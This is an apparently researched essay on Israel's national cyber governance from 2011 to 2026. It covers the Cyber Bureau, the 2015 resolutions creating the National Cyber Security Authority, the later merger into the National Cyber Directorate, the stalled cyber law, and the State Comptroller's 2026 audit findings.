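The Bureau supported Magshimim Leumit, a three-year programme for outstanding pupils aged 16 to 18 in Israel's outlying areas. It also set up a situation room to share information between the defence community, the public sector and companies, and a committee to define the cyber professions. Progress on the professions was slow, and by the end of the audit the Bureau had not devised a way to grade companies that offered services such as risk surveys and penetration tests.

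The university centres were established despite the cautious wording of 2011. Cohen and Freilich (2024), in *Israel*, a study for the Begin-Sadat Center, write that the Bureau's successor helped to establish cyber centres at universities across the country. Several date from the Bureau's years, including those at Tel Aviv University, the Hebrew University and Ben-Gurion University. Cohen and Freilich report that the number of academic cyber researchers rose from 30 in 2013 to 200 in 2019. The 2013 figure is close to the task force's count, but the increase depends partly on who counts as a cyber researcher, since a growing field with new grants gives people a reason to adopt the label.

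Ben-Israel came to head the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center at Tel Aviv University, and he had recommended such a centre in 2011. This gives him an interest in how people judge the results. It is not evidence that he designed the plan for his own benefit, because the recommendation did not name a university and several universities got centres. In *The National Cyber-Strategy of Israel and the INCB* (2015), he and Tabansky counted the growth of cyber education and research among the Bureau's successes, and disclosed in a note that they both belonged to the Blavatnik centre.

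Exports are harder to connect to the Bureau. Its list of early activities includes encouraging foreign companies to invest in Israel, but not the change in export licensing that the task force had requested and ministers had put in the work plan. The best-known figure also comes from the government's own cyber agency, which estimated in 2018 that Israel had a tenth of the world market (Cristiano, 2020, *Israel*, a chapter in a Routledge handbook on cyber strategy). Israeli security companies were selling abroad long before 2012, and without an estimate of what they would have sold anyway, the figure is of little help in judging the effect of the Bureau's programmes.

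### Whether Israel reached the top five

Resolution 3611 does not include the goal of placing Israel among the five leading countries by 2015. The Bureau kept the top-five goal but dropped the date, promising on its web page to reach it "within a relatively short number of years". The claim of success later appeared as a headline, for example on iHLS's *Israel is Among Five Global Cyber Powers*, an article about the Bureau's merger.

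Cohen and Freilich reach a similar result by a different method. They rank five countries in two tiers, with the United States alone in the first and Israel in the second with Russia, China and the United Kingdom. They also write that Israel has as many cyber start-ups as the rest of the world combined, excluding the United States. Their 2024 judgement concerns Israel's general standing, so it cannot establish whether the country met the task force's undefined target for 2015.

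Israel probably belongs in the top five for the size of its industry and for its military and intelligence capabilities. A ranking by how well a state protected ordinary businesses and citizens might have looked different, since in 2015 the Bureau still had no complete map of the organisations that needed protection. The task force had set out to improve both national capabilities and civilian protection, and a single ranking makes it easy to present success in one as success in the other.

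Even where Israel deserves the ranking, the Bureau may have had little to do with it. Cohen and Freilich attribute Israel's position to five factors: cooperation between the defence establishment and the rest of society, compulsory service, military training, education, and a culture of challenging authority. Most of these are older than the Bureau, which had a clear influence mainly on education and research.

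### Security and the market

Cristiano mainly objects that Israel conflates military strategy with civilian governance and the promotion of an industry. In his account, the task force treated cyberspace as a single national space with no substantial distinction between military and civilian parts. The state then supported companies founded by veterans of army units, and the companies' exports brought Israel revenue and political support abroad. He argues that this makes the militarisation of cyberspace profitable and that it has handed an important part of Israeli society to the country's "security and defense elites".

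Good evidence supports some of this. The task force wrote that civilian and security elements in cyberspace were intertwined and in some cases inseparable, and a single Bureau was given the job of both improving defence and encouraging industry. Cohen and Freilich report that graduates of Magshimim, a civilian programme for disadvantaged pupils, make up roughly 30% of Unit 8200's cyber personnel. When Netanyahu announced a new authority for civilian cyber defence in September 2014, he called it "in effect, the creation of an air force against new threats", according to the Government of Israel's *New National Authority for Operative Cyber Defense* (2014).

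But Cristiano overstates the case for the period before 2015. Resolution 3611 formally separated the special bodies from the "civilian space" and gave the army no authority over civilian computers. The government had also avoided giving the army that authority in 2002. Cristiano's strongest evidence of security personnel directing civilian defence concerns the later merger.

The formal line also had a drawback that bears on his argument. Cristiano describes how 43 members of Unit 8200 disclosed in 2014 that the unit collected private information about Palestinians and used it to pressure them. Because the army was exempt, the Bureau had no authority over such work, even as it promoted an industry that recruited heavily from the same units.

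Defenders of the model accept that the sectors are closely connected and credit this for its success. *חדשנות ישראלית בסייבר*, a paper from the 14th Herzliya Conference, described a unique ecosystem in which government, the defence establishment, universities, established companies and start-ups worked together. The conference had organised the discussion with the NCRD and the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, the two bodies Ben-Israel had led during the review. Cohen and the former deputy national security adviser Freilich call the relationship symbiotic. Their main example is the technology park in Beersheba, which opened in 2013 as a joint venture of the government, the city, the army and Ben-Gurion University. More than 70 companies have had offices there.

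This is a reasonable answer to anyone who doubts that the model produces companies and skilled people, but it does not address Cristiano's complaint about control. Security officials can have too much influence over civilian life even if the park is full of successful firms. The Bureau was poorly equipped to prevent that, because it had money to bring the sectors together but could not give orders to the most powerful of them.

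## How the 2011 choices shaped cyber governance, 2014–2026

Resolution 3611 left open whether a new body or an existing one such as NISA would defend the computers of ordinary companies and citizens. The task force had offered both options, and the Bureau and the Shin Bet ended up competing over the question.

### The Shin Bet or a new agency

The Shin Bet's main advantage was experience, since NISA had instructed the operators of vital systems for more than ten years. A new agency would have to hire and train people while the attacks continued, and would still depend on the Shin Bet for much of its information.

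A civilian agency might win companies' trust more easily than a secret service. A company that has been hacked has to let outsiders examine its systems, and often its customers' data. Many managers would hesitate to invite a secret service to do that, and the Tel Aviv Stock Exchange had already been reluctant to accept NISA's regulation. Extending NISA's work to the whole economy would also have brought a security service close to the data of people it did not suspect.

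Netanyahu chose to create a new authority in September 2014, and the government approved it on 15 February 2015. In the 2016 audit, the State Comptroller found that the papers ministers received before the meeting offered no alternative, and that the staff work did not set out the cost of the different options. The Bureau, one of the two contenders, had prepared the matter for ministers because Resolution 3611 made it responsible for proposing the new arrangement.

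Ben-Israel's part in the outcome is hard to see. Unlike Resolution 3611, neither of the two resolutions of February 2015 mentions him.

### The resolutions of February 2015

According to the Government of Israel's English translation, Resolution 2444 placed a National Cyber Security Authority (NCSA) beside the Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office. The Authority would direct the national defence against cyberattacks and raise the readiness of the whole economy through training, exercises and regulation. It would also run a national CERT, a centre that helps organisations handle attacks. The CERT would be the main point of contact between the defence community and the market, so a company could deal with a civilian office even when the warning came from an intelligence agency.

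The Bureau kept responsibility for policy and strategy. Together the two units formed the National Cyber Directorate, which the head of the Bureau also led.

The Shin Bet also stood to lose existing work. The Bureau had six months to outline how the protection of vital computer systems would move from the Shin Bet to the Authority within three years of the Authority's creation. In this the government went further than the task force, whose panel on vital systems had wanted to keep the existing division of responsibility. The Shin Bet kept its other statutory powers, and a secret annex governs the defence community's work with the Authority.

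Resolution 2444 also contains a national system for detecting attacks, analysing them and sharing warnings, which is close to the task force's defence shell. The Bureau had 90 days to recommend what information the system would collect and how the state would use, protect and share it. The attorney general then had to approve the balance between security and basic rights, an outside check that the task force's design lacked. The approval requirement did not limit the defence community's own monitoring.

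In Resolution 2443, *Advancing National Regulation and Governmental Leadership in Cyber Security* (2015), the Government of Israel told the ministries that already supervised parts of the economy to set up cyber units for their sectors, because it did not want to add regulators. A private clinic, for example, would get guidance from the health ministry, and the Authority would advise the ministry. The ministry's unit could use the ministry's existing legal powers over clinics. Where those powers did not cover cyber security, the unit could only make recommendations, and the ministry had to work out what changes in the law it needed.

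The resolution set stricter rules for the ministries' own computers. Each ministry had to appoint a cyber security administrator, meet an international security standard at its main and regional offices within two years, and spend at least 8% of its information technology budget on security. A director general could reduce this share to 6% in special circumstances. A new government unit, YAHAV, would guide the ministries and check their progress. The defence community was exempt, as it had been in 2011.

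The certification laboratory from the task force's recommendation 4b also reappeared, but the Bureau only had to examine whether to build one.

### The first audit and the merger

Almost a year later, much of this structure did not exist. The Comptroller found that by January 2016 the Bureau had not proposed a complete organisation for the Authority, although officials should have agreed on one by March 2015. The Bureau had also missed the August 2015 deadlines for the transfer outline and a draft cyber security law. The Authority's head took office nearly a year after the 2015 decision. The Comptroller also criticised the decision's wording for leaving each body's powers and responsibilities unclear.

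The audit gives some support to both sides of the earlier dispute. Several bodies under the Shin Bet's guidance were too slow to carry out its security requirements, including some it had guided for a relatively long time, so experience had not solved the problem of compliance. But the new civilian Authority did not recruit like a civilian agency, because the government had exempted its professional posts from public tenders on the grounds that they were urgent and required security clearance. The Comptroller thought the civil service committee had given too little weight to the Authority's civilian character. The closed process probably favoured candidates from the security services, which bears on Cristiano's complaint about the influence of security elites.

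Responsibility for most of the critical bodies eventually passed from the Shin Bet to the Directorate in 2017, according to the State Comptroller's *היערכות המדינה לאירועי סייבר ותפקודה במהלך מלחמת חרבות ברזל* (2026), an audit of how the state prepared for cyber incidents and performed during the war that began on 7 October 2023.

In late 2017 the government merged the Bureau and the Authority into a single agency, which kept the name National Cyber Directorate. The timing fitted Resolution 2444, which had allowed 2015–2017 for building the Authority and called for a recommendation on the permanent structure afterwards. The merger also made one person responsible, replacing an awkward arrangement in which the Authority's head bore full responsibility for its operations but the head of the Bureau approved its work plans.

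The merger also ended the separation of policy from execution that the task force's economic subcommittee had wanted. The Directorate now recommends national policy, instructs most critical bodies and measures how well they comply. Its head also chairs the steering committee that oversees the protection of those bodies. Yossi Karadi, a retired brigadier general, has headed the Directorate since May 2025.

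### Who is responsible for whom

Like the task force's diagram of 2011, the Comptroller's 2026 audit divides the country into five groups, though it draws them differently.

| Group | Size | Source of guidance | Force of the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Several dozen bodies | Directorate or Shin Bet | Binding by law |
| Ministries and their auxiliary units | Several dozen | YAHAV | Binding by government decision |
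| Organisations in sectors with a cyber unit | Thousands | The sector's unit | Depends on the unit's powers, which may be full, partial or absent |
| Essential organisations without guidance | Hundreds | Nobody | Recommendations only |
| Other businesses | Hundreds of thousands | Nobody | Recommendations, except for some digital services during the war |

Privacy law, with its rules on securing personal data, applies to everyone who keeps a database of such information.

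Ministries now receive state guidance, as do thousands of organisations that had none in 2011. Guidance is voluntary for the fourth group, which is harder to defend because the Directorate itself classes these organisations as essential and damage to them could stop vital services.

The sector units were also weaker than planned. Resolution 2443 set their size at five, three or one employees, depending on the damage an attack could do. The Directorate's budget covered the full cost of the posts in 2015 and 2016 and half from 2017 to 2019, after which the ministries had to pay. Eight units were operating at the time of the audit, and the Comptroller found significant weakness in some of them. One ministry replied that it had the power to give cyber instructions but lacked the budget to use all the tools it needed.

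The finance ministry's budget division defended the arrangement, arguing that each ministry was responsible for its own sector and should decide how important cyber security was, and that the early subsidy was always meant to be temporary. This is consistent with the 2015 decision. But a successful attack on one sector can damage others, and a ministry that pays from its own budget has little reason to consider that damage. The task force had raised this problem when it warned about linked failures.

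For ordinary businesses and citizens, the Directorate mainly offers voluntary help. On 4 November 2026 it announced a free portal where anyone can check a suspicious link and registered organisations can have their email servers, suppliers and other digital assets assessed, according to Xinhua's *Israel launches national cyber portal* (2026). The portal resembles the security tools for organisations and citizens that the task force proposed in recommendation 8.

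### More than a decade without a cyber law

A government resolution can instruct ministries, but only legislation can oblige a private company to report an attack or improve its defences. Resolution 2444 called for a draft law within six months, but the government was still working on a draft ten years later.

The Comptroller reports that officials had agreed for many years that a law was necessary. Opposition to it came partly from a fear that the state would interfere in private organisations, especially businesses. Privacy is a related difficulty, because an agency that directs the defence of a company's computers may be able to see the personal data on them.

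In August 2021 the government appointed an interministerial team under the director general of the Prime Minister's Office and gave it 180 days to recommend changes. The team met four times between May and July 2022. It stopped when the director general left, though the Directorate also cited early elections as a reason. The Directorate then continued working on the draft on its own.

In June 2023 it compared Israel with Germany, Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and the United States. These countries generally required critical and essential organisations to report significant incidents and maintain proper protection. Israel had no general law imposing either duty. That month Netanyahu told the intelligence minister, Gila Gamliel, and the head of the National Security Council to form a team and submit a first recommendation within six weeks. The Directorate planned to publish a draft in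 December, but the war changed its priorities.

The war also produced a narrower law. Hosting companies and digital service providers connect to many other organisations, so an attack on one can spread widely. Before the war nobody could give them binding cyber instructions, and the Directorate said that some did not cooperate during incidents. Emergency regulations took effect on 8 November 2023, and a temporary law replaced them on 6 December. It worked as follows:

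1. A provider suffers an attack that meets the law's definition of a severe cyber attack.
2. The Directorate, the Shin Bet or the defence ministry's security department may give the provider binding instructions for dealing with it, under conditions set in the law.
3. The agency reports such cases to the attorney general and the Knesset's foreign affairs and defence committee.

The Directorate said that it had not needed to use these powers up to April 2024, and that the law's mere existence had helped. By the end of August it had reported some cases involving binding instructions. The Knesset passed the law for seven months and later extended it to 17 November 2025.

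The temporary law partly addresses concerns about oversight, since it limits the powers to serious attacks and requires reports to people outside the agencies. It is less useful as a precedent for regulating the whole economy, because it covered one sector in wartime and dealt with attacks already under way. A general law would also impose permanent duties on organisations that had not been attacked.

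In January 2024 Netanyahu told the Directorate to submit the general law to the ministerial committee on legislation within three months. The Directorate circulated one draft in March and another in November. The November draft would require essential organisations to report severe attacks and maintain proper protection, and would give the sector units powers over those organisations. Some organisations would still have to report the same attack to several authorities.

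By June 2025 the ministries had not resolved their disagreements. The Directorate said the two main obstacles were the budget and finding common ground among 14 regulators, each with its own characteristics. Both obstacles result partly from Resolution 2443. The government avoided creating a new regulator by regulating through existing ministries, but this also increased the number of bodies that had to agree on a law.

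The National Security Council told the Comptroller that drafting the law was the Directorate's job, and that until November 2024 the Directorate had not asked for help with the disputes. It also said there had been no discussions of the law with the prime minister since June 2023.

Parliament did strengthen privacy law during the same period. In August 2024 it passed an amendment allowing the Privacy Protection Authority to fine organisations up to NIS 320,000 for each breach of the data security rules. The state can therefore fine a clinic for protecting patients' records poorly, but its power to make organisations keep working through a cyberattack depends on their sector.

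Ynet's 2026 article *State comptroller* reported that the government had approved the cyber bill ahead of its first reading. At that point, it had not passed any of the three Knesset readings that a government bill needs.

### The audit of June 2026

The Comptroller began the second major audit in February 2023, widened it after the war began and completed the checks in June 2025. The auditors examined the Prime Minister's Office, the Directorate, the Shin Bet, the National Security Council, several ministries and seven sector units. They sent a questionnaire to 21 other important bodies, including ministries, universities, local authorities and operators of essential services. All 21 replied and supplied documents, and the auditors held detailed meetings with 11.

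According to the Comptroller's summary, 20 of the 21 bodies had at least one gap before the war in planning how to handle incidents or in putting those plans into practice. Seven scored 60 or less out of 100 for the basic organisation and tools needed to manage a serious incident. Two had no system for monitoring security events, but both corrected this during the audit.

The Directorate objected that the 21 bodies were not a representative sample, that different rules applied to them, and that the scores ignored alternative safeguards. The questionnaire records a missing recommended control as a gap even if the organisation reduces the same risk in another way. The Comptroller agreed that the sample was not representative but defended the method as a way to compare all the bodies equally, and pointed out that the Directorate's own 2023 survey had also left out alternative safeguards. The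 scores are therefore useful evidence of common weaknesses, but not of how well the economy as a whole would withstand an attack.

The findings about the government itself do not depend on the questionnaire. Resolution 84/B created the steering committee in 2002. The task force had wanted the new headquarters to replace it, but it survived the Bureau, the Authority and the merger. Its members now include the head of the Privacy Protection Authority, a role missing from the 2011 review's published lists. The committee met only five times from 2020 to May 2025 (in December 2020, January and December 2022, June 2023 and December 2024), and not at all during the first 14 months of the war.

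The committee's chair must also report to ministers every six months, a duty its heads were already neglecting at the time of the 2016 audit. The problem continued after the chair moved to a specialised cyber agency, the Directorate. The Comptroller found that the Directorate had not submitted these reports from 2020 to June 2025. It had sent one summary of the committee's work in 2020, with security ratings for critical bodies from 2017 to 2019, and it circulated minutes of later meetings, with average ratings.

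The security cabinet was also poorly informed. In the decade before the war and up to June 2025, it held only one discussion devoted to cyber security, in June 2018. The Directorate replied that it was in constant contact with the political leadership and sent the prime minister's military secretary a weekly written report. It had also warned Netanyahu and other ministers in June 2023 about weak protection in parts of the economy. The prime minister therefore knew about the problem, but the rest of the cabinet had less opportunity to question the Directorate or compare cyber security with other demands on the budget.

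Some of the neglected duties came directly from Resolution 3611, which required the Bureau to define a national reference threat, the range of attacks the country should prepare for, and to review it every year. By the time the Directorate's head approved a new version in September 2023, a month before the war, the previous one was many years old. The unit that advised the economic sectors did not use the reference threat in its guidance. Israel also held no national cyber exercise in the six years before the war.

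The Jerusalem Post's *Israel audit flags cyber gaps, urges national action to strengthen security* quotes the Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, as calling the gaps a "comprehensive and significant warning". Yet according to statements by the Directorate and the Shin Bet, the two agencies responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, no single cyber incident significantly harmed Israel's economy from the start of the war to June 2025. The Directorate nevertheless put the total cost of cyber attacks at NIS 12 billion a year, and it recorded hundreds of incidents with the potential for serious damage in the war's first seven months.

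The result could mean that the defences worked where they mattered most. Critical infrastructure had binding instructions, and the Directorate strengthened other organisations once the war began. Luck or the attackers' limited abilities may also have helped. The auditors could not settle this from the incident records, because the Directorate lacked essential details about many of the serious cases, including some it needed to investigate and learn from them.
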